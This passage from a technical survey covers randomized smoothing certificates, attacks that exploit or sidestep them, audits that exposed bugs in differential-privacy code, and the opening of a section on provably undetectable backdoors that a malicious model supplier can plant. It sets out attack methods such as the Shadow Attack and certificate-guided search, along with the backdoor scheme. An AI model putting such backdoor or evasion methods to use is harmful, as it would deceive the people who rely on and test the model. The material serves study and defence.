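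The organisers also now require a counterexample's input to satisfy the input limits exactly. Earlier rules allowed small violations to accommodate rounding, so a proof and a counterexample to the same claim could both count as correct. If the output breaks the claim only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise a rival's proof.

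A more thorough fix is for verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate, simpler program can check each step. Some tools can already do this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal for the competition. A checker would catch mistakes like the one in the shared library, but it would catch the backdoors that Szász and colleagues planted only if the proof also described the arithmetic of the computer running the network.

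## Randomized smoothing and what its certificate says

Large networks are hard to verify because a verifier has to bound what every part of the network can do. Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. A theorem converts that answer's share of the votes into a certified radius. The certificate covers the result of the vote, not the network on its own.

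Most smoothing certificates use Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual threat model for CIFAR-10 instead limits the change to each value separately. A change of size 1.0 in Euclidean distance could alter one value by 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

### From votes to a radius

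Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It starts from a base classifier f, usually a neural network that has trained on noisy images. The noise z is Gaussian, which means that each colour value changes by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

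$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr[f(x+z)=c],\qquad z\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

To certify one image, the defender takes four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies, and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies, and count how often it gives the candidate. The copies have to be fresh because a candidate that won one sample tends to look too strong in that same sample.
3. From this count, compute p_A, a lower bound on the candidate's true share of the votes. The chance that the bound is too high is at most 0.1%.
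4. If p_A is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, take p_B = 1 − p_A as an upper bound on the share of any other answer, and compute the radius.

The radius is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this gives 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If the defender could show that the runner-up had only 2% of the votes, the radius would be 0.83. The four-step procedure gives up this gain because it never estimates p_B separately.

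The theorem holds because the noisy copies form a round cloud of points centred on the image, and an attacker who changes the image by δ only moves the whole cloud by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes cannot change much.

Cohen and colleagues found the exact limit by identifying the base classifier that would lose the most votes. The defender knows only that f gives the winning answer on a share p_A of the original cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the cloud's movement separates those points from the rest, and they all lie on the side the cloud is moving away from. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, shows that no other arrangement loses more votes.

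Only distance along the direction of movement now matters. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud, and the attack moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it. With two possible answers, the winner therefore keeps a share of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of size 0.4 leaves the winner with at least 68% of the votes. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and beyond that the other answer could win.

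The theorem holds for any base classifier f. It is also tight, because for any change larger than r there is some base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer would change. A real network is unlikely to behave like this worst case, so its true radius is probably larger, but we cannot prove that from the vote shares alone. Lecuyer and colleagues earlier proved a smaller radius for the same kind of vote, using inequalities from differential privacy. Designers of language model defences have since applied similar voting to prompts.

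### What the samples can establish

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a large neural network, so the certificate relies on a statistical estimate. In smoothing, the attacker chooses only the image, and the defender draws the noise from a known distribution, so samples are good evidence about an average over that distribution. Random tests are poor evidence about inputs that an attacker chooses, so the theorem is needed to get from the average to the worst case.

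The certificate depends on the defender controlling the noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks on smoothing by someone who can influence the computer's random number generator. The altered generator still passed the official randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute, at their default settings. The theorem remains correct, but it doesn't apply under these attacks because they violate its assumption about the noise.

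Sampling also limits the size of the radius. Suppose that all n copies get the same answer. With a failure probability α, the best available lower bound on the vote share is α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is

$$r_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

If all 100,000 noisy samples get the same vote and α = 0.001, the lower bound on that class's probability is 0.99993 and the certified radius is about 3.8σ. The bound follows the same reasoning as the rule of three, but at 99.9% confidence instead of 95%. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 6.9 in 100,000. With σ = 0.25, the radius therefore cannot exceed about 0.95, even for a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. This maximum grows very slowly with the number of samples, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes.

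Each certificate has a failure probability of 0.1%, so if a defender certifies 50,000 images, up to 50 certificates could be wrong on average. An attacker who can request certificates for thousands of inputs might therefore collect a few false ones.

The deployed system also differs from g, the exact majority vote, because it estimates that vote from a sample. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this difference without leaving the certified radius. A change slightly smaller than r can bring the vote so close to even that the sample doesn't show which answer is ahead, and the system then abstains. The certificate protects against a change of answer but doesn't prevent this abstention. On unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, the system abstained 12% of the time with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000.

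The number of samples also makes certification slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 of them at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. But the samples can run in parallel. A prediction without a certificate also needs far fewer samples, and took 0.15 seconds with 100.

### Results on ImageNet

In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. On a sample of 500 images, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at r = 0.5 and 12% at r = 3. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Larger radii need more noise, which hides the contents of the photograph, so accuracy fell even on unaltered images, from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

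*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combines two existing networks without training either further. The first is a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures. Each noisy copy passes through it once and then goes to the second network, an ordinary image classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies to the pair without a new proof. The pair has about 857 million parameters and certified 71.1% of 1,000 photographs at r = 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

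Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step was faster and gave more accurate classifications. They suggest that the first step already uses all the information in the noisy image, and that later steps can only lose some of it.

A denoiser can still misjudge the noise and produce a picture unlike those the classifier learned from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that causes especially bad errors of this kind, much as PGD searches for adversarial examples, and trains the classifier on the resulting pictures. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. With 10,000 noisy copies, its basic version took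 6 seconds per photograph, compared with almost four minutes for the 2022 method. The table gives results for the larger version.

| Method | Photographs tested | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | not given |
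| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 photographs, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022. The improvement at r = 3 is more convincing, although an older method that Carlini and colleagues list had already reached 23.4% at that radius. The classifiers also differ. When Lei and colleagues repeated the 2022 method with a less accurate classifier, it certified 61.0% at r = 0.5.

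Some researchers also report the average certified radius, which counts a wrong answer as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that labels every image a cat has an unlimited true radius on every picture of a cat, which outweighs any number of zeros. They found that training methods had raised the average while making models less robust on difficult images. They achieved the best average on CIFAR-10 by deliberately discarding those images during training.

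Two lines of work try to remove the method's compromises. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that σ may vary from image to image, as long as it stays constant within each certified region. A defender can then use little noise where a small radius is enough and more elsewhere. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use no noise. Their networks, like SortNet but for Euclidean distance, limit by design how far a score can move, so a certificate needs no samples and has no failure probability. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer, but Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion on ImageNet.

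### Limits in high dimension

The formula for r does not depend on d, the number of colour values in the image, so smoothing scales easily to large images when changes are measured by Euclidean distance. But it can't practically certify large images against attackers who may change every value by a small amount, because a limit of 8/255 on each value allows a Euclidean change of up to √d × 8/255. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so the certified radius would have to be at least 12.2. Even if the classifier gave the same answer on all 100,000 copies, that radius would require σ = 3.2, which is more than three times the full range from black to white and too much noise for any classifier to recognise anything.

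A different kind of noise might seem to offer a way out, and Cohen and colleagues hoped that it would. Three results from 2020 show how little room there is:

- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that any noise that protects every base classifier against such attackers must have a variance that grows in proportion to d, for 99% of the pixels.
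- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that for a broad class of noise distributions the largest certifiable change per value shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Ordinary Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.
- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives the same rate for every smoothing method that uses only the vote share. It also rules out useful certificates from such methods at Euclidean radii that grow with d.

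Cohen and colleagues had been more optimistic about Euclidean distance, because a large photograph remains recognisable under more noise than a small one, which would allow a larger σ and a larger radius. But the experiments in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, which also measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes, produced radii of similar size on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values.

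For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, a later bound limits the certified Euclidean radius to roughly 5σ for images of any size. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes the bound from a proof by Wu and colleagues, which shows that the radius is at most 5/√d times a quantity related to the length of the noise. The paper concludes that the radius shrinks as images grow, but the bound doesn't imply this when σ is fixed, because the length of the noise then grows in proportion to √d and cancels the 1/√d. In practice, the number of samples sets a lower limit.

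These results do not rule out methods that use more information than the vote share. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions one such method that gives larger radii but is 100 times slower. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) singles out double sampling, whose designers proved that it can certify Euclidean radii proportional to √d.

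### An unchanged answer may be wrong

Apart from errors due to sampling or computer rounding, the certificate correctly guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within the certified radius. Critics of smoothing question how useful this guarantee is, but they do not claim to have found a different answer inside a valid radius.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that papers often wrongly present the certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of answer, and the two distances are the same only if the current answer is right. Suppose that a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 labels a cat "dog" in 99% of the votes. The certified radius is 1.16, and the classifier will still call the cat a dog anywhere within it. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of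 a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same answer with a vote share of 75%. At σ = 0.5, every image gets a certified radius of 0.34.

Test results avoid this problem because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. Once the model is in use, however, nobody has the correct label to check its answer against. The defender also sees only the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot use a certificate to tell clean images from attacked ones.

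They are right about this, but the certificate is still useful to the defender. Suppose that the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and that an image arrives with a certified radius of 0.6. The original must lie within 0.5 of the image that arrived, so it is inside the certified region and would have got the same answer. The defender cannot tell whether anyone altered the image, but knows that an alteration of this size did not change the answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The same reasoning shows that a partition vote can protect a model whose training data already contain poison.

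This conclusion depends entirely on the limit of 0.5. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which ignores that limit and looks for changes that are large in Euclidean distance but hard to notice. It penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall shifts in colour, and changes that differ between the red, green and blue values. The result resembles a soft shadow across the picture. The attack also averages its loss over 400 noisy copies, so that nearly all of them get the same wrong label and the certified radius is large. In one example, a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius.

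The attack found a wrong answer for every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the false certificates were on average larger than those of natural images, but their own measurements support this only in part:

| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
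| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On ImageNet, the attacked images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. The attack tried only ten target categories to save time, so a more thorough search might have found larger radii. These results are still a problem for a defender who treats a large radius as a sign that nobody has tampered with an image.

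Certificates from interval bounds have the same problem. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks with these certificates, at a limit of 8/255 per value. The networks gave a wrong answer with a certificate on about 33% of the attacked images, but a correct answer with a certificate on only about 28% of natural images.

Ghiasi and colleagues concede that their false certificates are "technically correct", because each attacked image is far from any image that the classifier labels differently. The title of their paper is misleading, since the attack broke no certificate. It did show that certificates are unreliable for detecting attacks or confirming labels, even though the proof is sound.

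Cullen and colleagues fear that people will use certificates in this way, resulting in "more security theater than actual security". They expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent, which is their answer to the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement. This is a prediction, and they call for research into how people understand such guarantees. They also note that a radius is hard to interpret on its own. A radius of 2 might cover only trivial changes in one dataset but include images of entirely different things in another.

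### Using certificates to guide an attack

A certificate tells an attacker where not to look. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, turned this into an attack with two stages:

1. Starting from the original image, step just outside its certified radius in the direction that brings the top two answers closest together. Repeat from the new point, each time jumping past the region that its certificate rules out, until the answer changes.
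2. The altered image now has a certificate for its wrong answer. Move back towards the original by slightly less than that radius, which cannot restore the right answer, and repeat to make the change as small as possible.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the median size of a successful change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, and the attack took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for PGD. But the attack succeeded on only 63% of the ImageNet photographs, while PGD succeeded on 82%, so PGD's success on harder photographs may explain part of the difference. The attack's successful changes were still smaller relative to each photograph's certified radius, exceeding it by 127%, compared with 211% for PGD.

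These attacks also help show how conservative the certificates are. On CIFAR-10, the best attacks typically needed a perturbation 56% larger than the certified radius, so the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer lies between those two values.

Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the answer and keeping both the radius and the vote shares secret, because anyone who has the vote shares and σ can compute the radius. This advice makes sense against an outsider who can only send queries, but it adds little against an attacker who has the model and can run the noisy copies independently. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, defenders should expect such an attacker. Cullen and colleagues also suggest that using certificates may compromise security, but the harm is small compared with the benefit. An attacker can search somewhat faster for changes outside the certified radius,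 while Carlini and colleagues note that undefended classifiers often have almost no accuracy left at r = 0.5, where the smoothed classifier kept a guaranteed 71.1%.

### Attackers who need not stay close

A change that is small by one measure of distance can fall outside a certificate that uses another. At r = 0.5 on ImageNet, the certificate covers changing every colour value by only about a third of a brightness step. Changing every value by a full step, which nobody would notice, moves the photograph a distance of 1.5. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, r = 0.5 covers just over two steps per value. Cullen and colleagues prove the general rule for converting a certificate from one measure to another, and note that rotating or shifting a picture is unlikely to be covered by any of the usual measures.

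*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, raises the more basic objection that real attackers need not stay close to any starting point. A spammer can send any message that sells the product and passes the filter, and does not have to start with a particular message and change it imperceptibly. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a real system and attacker that fit those rules. They call a rough outline of such an analysis "the bare minimum".

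This objection weakens the case for smoothing as a security measure more than any other. A better theorem or more samples would enlarge the certified radius, but neither would give the attacker a reason to stay inside it. The objection applies equally to adversarial training and to verifiers, whose results also depend on a small distance. A small-distance certificate is useful when the attacker has to start from a given image and a person would notice a larger change. Even then, a defender would have to check that the changes people fail to notice lie within the certified radius, and the Shadow Attack produced many that do not.

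## Differential privacy and the attacks that check it

The inequalities in the first proof for randomized smoothing came from differential privacy, which limits what a program's output can reveal about any one record in its data. This limit matters in machine learning because people train models on medical images, emails and text messages, and an attacker can sometimes recover whole training examples from the finished model. Researchers in differential privacy routinely use proofs to bound the privacy loss ε from above and attacks to bound it from below.

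### What ε limits

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

When ε is small, each outcome is almost as likely with the extra record as without it. The slack δ is roughly the probability that the ε bound fails. It must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, or an algorithm that published one random record in full could satisfy the definition. A common choice is 10⁻⁵.

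The inequality has to hold for every dataset, including unrealistic ones, and for an attacker who already knows all the other records. It also covers anything anyone later computes from the output, so further analysis of the trained model cannot raise ε.

The standard attack is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who cannot tell whether a record was there cannot reconstruct it either, so limiting membership inference also limits more ambitious attacks. Suppose the record is included with probability 1/2. If δ = 0, the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1, 98% for ε = 4 and 99.97% for ε = 8.

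The guarantee is for one record. If somebody contributes ten records, the bound for that person is ten times as large.

### Private training

The simplest private algorithm publishes a count with random noise added. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is enough to hide that change. The standard deviation is about 4.8 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which hardly matters in a count of 10,000 patients but makes a count of ten useless.

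The usual method for neural networks, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), applies the same idea to each step of training:

1. Draw a random batch, including each record with a small fixed probability.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer than that.
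4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise in proportion to C.
5. Update the parameters with the noisy sum, add this step's privacy loss to the running total, and repeat.

Clipping limits how far one record can push the model, and the noise hides that push. The accounting in the last step greatly affects what privacy guarantee can be proved. Simply adding up the ε of every training step gives a total above 10,000 for an accurate network, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. In 2016 Abadi and colleagues found a better way to combine the steps and proved values below 10 for the same algorithm. This lowered the upper bound on ε without changing how private the algorithm was.

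### From an attack to a lower bound

An audit runs the definition in reverse. The auditor picks a record, called a canary, and trains many models with it and many without. An attack then labels each model "present" or "absent". Let T be the share of models with the canary that the attack labels correctly (the true positive rate), and F the share of models without it that the attack wrongly labels "present" (the false positive rate). If S is the set of models that the attack labels "present", the definition requires T ≤ e^ε F + δ, and therefore

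$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{T-\delta}{F}.$$

With T = 10%, F = 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ln(99.99), or about 4.6. On equal numbers of models with and without the canary, the attack is right 99% of the time when it outputs "present", but its average accuracy is only 55%, which makes it look almost harmless.

The auditor can only estimate T and F. Suppose the estimates come from 1,000 models of each kind, with 100 correct detections and one false alarm. The Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates exact confidence limits for a proportion, gives a lower limit of 8.2% for T and an upper limit of 0.56% for F. With these limits, the lower bound on ε is 2.7 at 95% confidence, compared with 4.6 if the estimates are treated as exact. With 100,000 models of each kind and the same rates, the bound would be 4.4.

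Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Adversary Instantiation* with CIFAR-10 models that had a proved ε of 4. Their simplest attack had T = 1.7% and F = 0.2%, which would give an ε of 2.1 if the rates were exact, but the confidence limits reduced it to 0.31. By the same logic as the rule of three, the most they could have obtained from 1,000 trials was 5.60, even with an attack that was right every time.

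### A false guarantee in published code

In 2022 Stevens and colleagues released Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips at each layer. It reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the code in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. Their canary was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus the canary, and guessed that a model had seen the canary if its loss on it was below 2.64. This gave 4,922 correct detections and 174 false alarms. The ratio between them is 28, but the claimed ε of 0.21 allows only about 1.2. Confidence limits of 4,491 for the detections and 274 for the false alarms, with a chance of error below one in ten billion, still put ε above 2.79. Training a thousand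 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence.

The cause was that the code divided by the batch size, 4,096, twice. The loss was an average over the batch, so each record's gradient had already been divided by the batch size before the code clipped it. The code then divided by the batch size again when it calculated how much noise to add, which made the noise 4,096 times too weak. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, but the model is much less accurate with the right amount.

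The audit refuted the privacy guarantee for the program but did not invalidate the proof for the algorithm. Similarly, coding errors in robustness verifiers produced false certificates even though the underlying methods were sound. Tramèr and colleagues open with computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some of his code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." They knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes.

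Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, planted bugs to see which ones an audit could catch. In one test, the random number generator could produce only 100 different noise patterns. The official example code for JAX, a Google software library, once contained a similar error. Their audit caught this bug and two others, but they expect it to miss some kinds of bug, such as a biased choice of batches. Audits that look only at inputs and outputs also struggle with long chains of private components. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) therefore proposes a "privacy debugger" for developers, which audits with partial knowledge of the code.

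### A step missing from the proof

Sometimes the proof describes a slightly different algorithm from the one the program runs. Many programs divide the noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size, which is the number of records times the sampling probability. The usual proof covers the noisy sum but not the division. Dividing by a constant would be harmless, but this divisor changes when somebody adds a record. With five records instead of four, the noise in each update is 20% smaller, and an attacker can measure the noise level very precisely in a model with thousands of parameters.

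*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) audited single training steps of four published methods on datasets of four and five records. All four leaked more than their claimed guarantees allow. Three of the methods use Opacus, Meta's software library for private training. An earlier audit of Opacus on a small dataset had found a leak of about 2.5 where the software reported 1.2.

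Audits of this kind take too much computation to run on large datasets, so the evidence there comes from calculation. Wang and colleagues calculate that for three of the four methods, the guarantee for one step is still noticeably weaker than claimed with 60,000 images. The leak reveals the exact number of records, which helps only an attacker who knows how many other records there are. Few real attackers know that, but the definition of differential privacy assumes one who does, so the stated ε is wrong. Fixing the divisor without reference to the data would remove the leak.

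### How close the bounds come

In 2021 Nasr and colleagues compared six attackers of increasing power. The weakest could only query the finished model about an ordinary record. The strongest chose the entire dataset, inserted a gradient directly into training and saw the model after every step. With the strongest attacker, the measured lower bound on privacy loss matched the proved upper bound. A proof can therefore give a tighter bound for DP-SGD only if it assumes a weaker attacker.

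Two years later, Nasr and colleagues came close to the upper bound on ordinary datasets by using the distribution of the noise. The general formula must hold for every private algorithm, and Gaussian noise leaks less than the worst of them. With Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best possible attack has a true positive rate T of about 7.7% at a false positive rate F of 0.1%. The general formula converts these rates into a lower bound on ε of only 4.3, but an auditor who knows that the noise is Gaussian can infer the full 8. In one comparison, this knowledge gave a tight estimate from 1,000 observations, while the general formula needed 100 million. Two training runs were enough because every training step supplies observations.

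*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reduced the number of training runs an audit needs to one. The auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains a single model, and guesses the result of each flip, skipping the doubtful ones. Differential privacy limits how many of these guesses are likely to be right. If 95 of 100 guesses are correct, ε is at least about 2.2 at 95% confidence, ignoring δ.

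| Audit | What the attacker can do | Proved ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | query the final model about an ordinary record | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | choose the dataset, insert gradients, see every step | 2 | about 2 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | insert gradients, see every step | 8 | 5.80 or 7.09, depending on the statistical method |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | insert one image, see the final model | 8 | about 1.6 |
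| Steinke and colleagues, 2023 | insert many canaries in one run, see every step | 4 | 1.8 |

In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) obtained higher empirical estimates of ε than earlier audits for attackers who see only the final model. The privacy proof holds for any starting parameters, so they chose the worst ones they could construct. For models with a proven ε of 10, their audits gave estimates of 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10.

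Recent work has mostly reduced the computation that audits need. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) detects violations before a single training run has finished. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines why one-run audits of some algorithms seem to fall short of the true ε no matter how many canaries they use. Results are weak partly because a yes-or-no guess discards the strength of the signal. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep that information and get tighter bounds from one run.

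Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that audits now come within about 30% of the proved bound under many threat models. They caution that the tightest published lower bounds use statistical shortcuts that can inflate them, so some are not strictly valid.

### What a gap can mean

When an audit gives a lower bound of 1.6 on ε and the proof gives an upper bound of 8, the audit alone cannot show whether the proof is loose or the attack is weak. For DP-SGD, audits with the strongest attackers partly answer this by showing that the proof is tight for the threat model it assumes.

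That threat model is often unrealistic, however. The proof assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model, because nobody knows how to analyse a neural network's training without this assumption. The assumption is fair in federated learning, where many devices train a model together and exchange updates. But a company that trains on its own computers can keep the intermediate models secret. It can therefore enforce a weaker threat model, which a defender against adversarial examples usually cannot do. The true ε for that setting may be well below the proved one, but nobody has yet proved by how much.

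Modi and colleagues deliberately widened the gap. Their version of DP-SGD regularly discards the records with the largest gradients, up to a tenth of the dataset over the whole of training. They prove that this leaves the upper bound unchanged. The size of each record's gradient depends only on that record and the already private model, so adding a record cannot change the sizes for the others. Suppose one dataset has gradients of size 9, 5 and 3, and another has the same gradients plus one of size 7. Discarding the two largest from each leaves 3 in the first and 5 and 3 in the second, so the datasets still differ by one record.

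The filter sharply reduced the audited ε. At a proved ε of 10, the estimate from one type of canary fell from 3.46 to 0 on MNIST and from 2.93 to 0 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filtered algorithm is more private than its proof shows, or current audits miss some privacy leakage.

The second explanation is plausible because canaries are unusual records, which the filter is designed to remove. Modi and colleagues tried an adaptive attack with a canary optimised to escape the filter, but the filter still caught it early in training. A stronger attacker, who could insert gradients, used two groups of canaries that cancelled each other out until the filter removed one group. This raised the audited figure from 4.43 to 27.26, which shows that the filter can make some leaks worse. The higher figure doesn't contradict the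 proved bound of 10 for one record, because it is for hundreds of canaries together.

An audited ε near zero is therefore the same kind of evidence as an empirical defence passing its tests. HAMP, a defence with no privacy proof, shows the risk of relying on such evidence alone. It disguises a model's confidence but leaves its predicted labels unchanged. An attack that uses only predicted labels, on shifted and mirrored copies of an image, detected 28.5% of mislabelled canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If somebody finds a similar attack on the filtered version of DP-SGD, users of that version will still have the proved bound of 10 on ε.

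### The dispute over large values of ε

Researchers disagree about whether a bound of 10 is useful. Modi and colleagues call the worst-case implications of ε = 8 "dubious", since e⁸ is about 3,000. But lowering ε to small values greatly reduces accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 results they cite, the best model with ε near 1 was 60% accurate, and getting above 80% took an ε of about 8. Models trained without differential privacy exceed 99%.

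The factor of 3,000 somewhat overstates the problem for DP-SGD. At ε = 8, the general definition allows an attacker to guess membership correctly up to 99.97% of the time. The limit is about 80% for Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵, which approximates the total noise in DP-SGD. This is still a weak guarantee, because an attacker who accepts one false alarm per thousand non-members could identify about one member in thirteen.

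Defenders of large ε values reply that private training stops known attacks even when the proven guarantee is weak. Carlini and colleagues argued that language models might be safe in practice even at ε = 100,000, where the guarantee is meaningless. The best support comes from a 2023 experiment by Nasr and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 models with clipping but no noise. An attacker who saw only the final model could show an ε of between 23 and 41. When they added enough noise to prove an ε of 8, the same kind of attack showed an ε of only about 1.6.

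So the noise protects people against the attacks researchers have tried. But anyone who relies on the 1.6 figure is relying on an empirical defence, and only the figure of 8 covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Annamalai and De Cristofaro obtained higher figures, which is a reason for caution, although their attacker chose the model's starting parameters and a real trainer would not normally allow that.

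The stated ε also covers only the data used in the private part of training. Developers often take a language model trained on public text without privacy and fine-tune it privately on sensitive data. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security, because the original training data remain exposed. Google instead trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, with differential privacy throughout. Its developers described it as the largest openly released model trained this way to date, although it is small by current standards.

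## A proof that some backdoors cannot be found by testing

Audits can catch honest mistakes, such as the private training code that added far too little noise, but flaws that a supplier deliberately hides are harder to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious supplier can give a model a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal.

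In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications it held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, such as a different last digit in the amount requested, that gets the loan approved. It can sell this service to applicants. Random checks will not expose the scheme, because genuine applications almost never contain the right change.

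### What "undetectable" means

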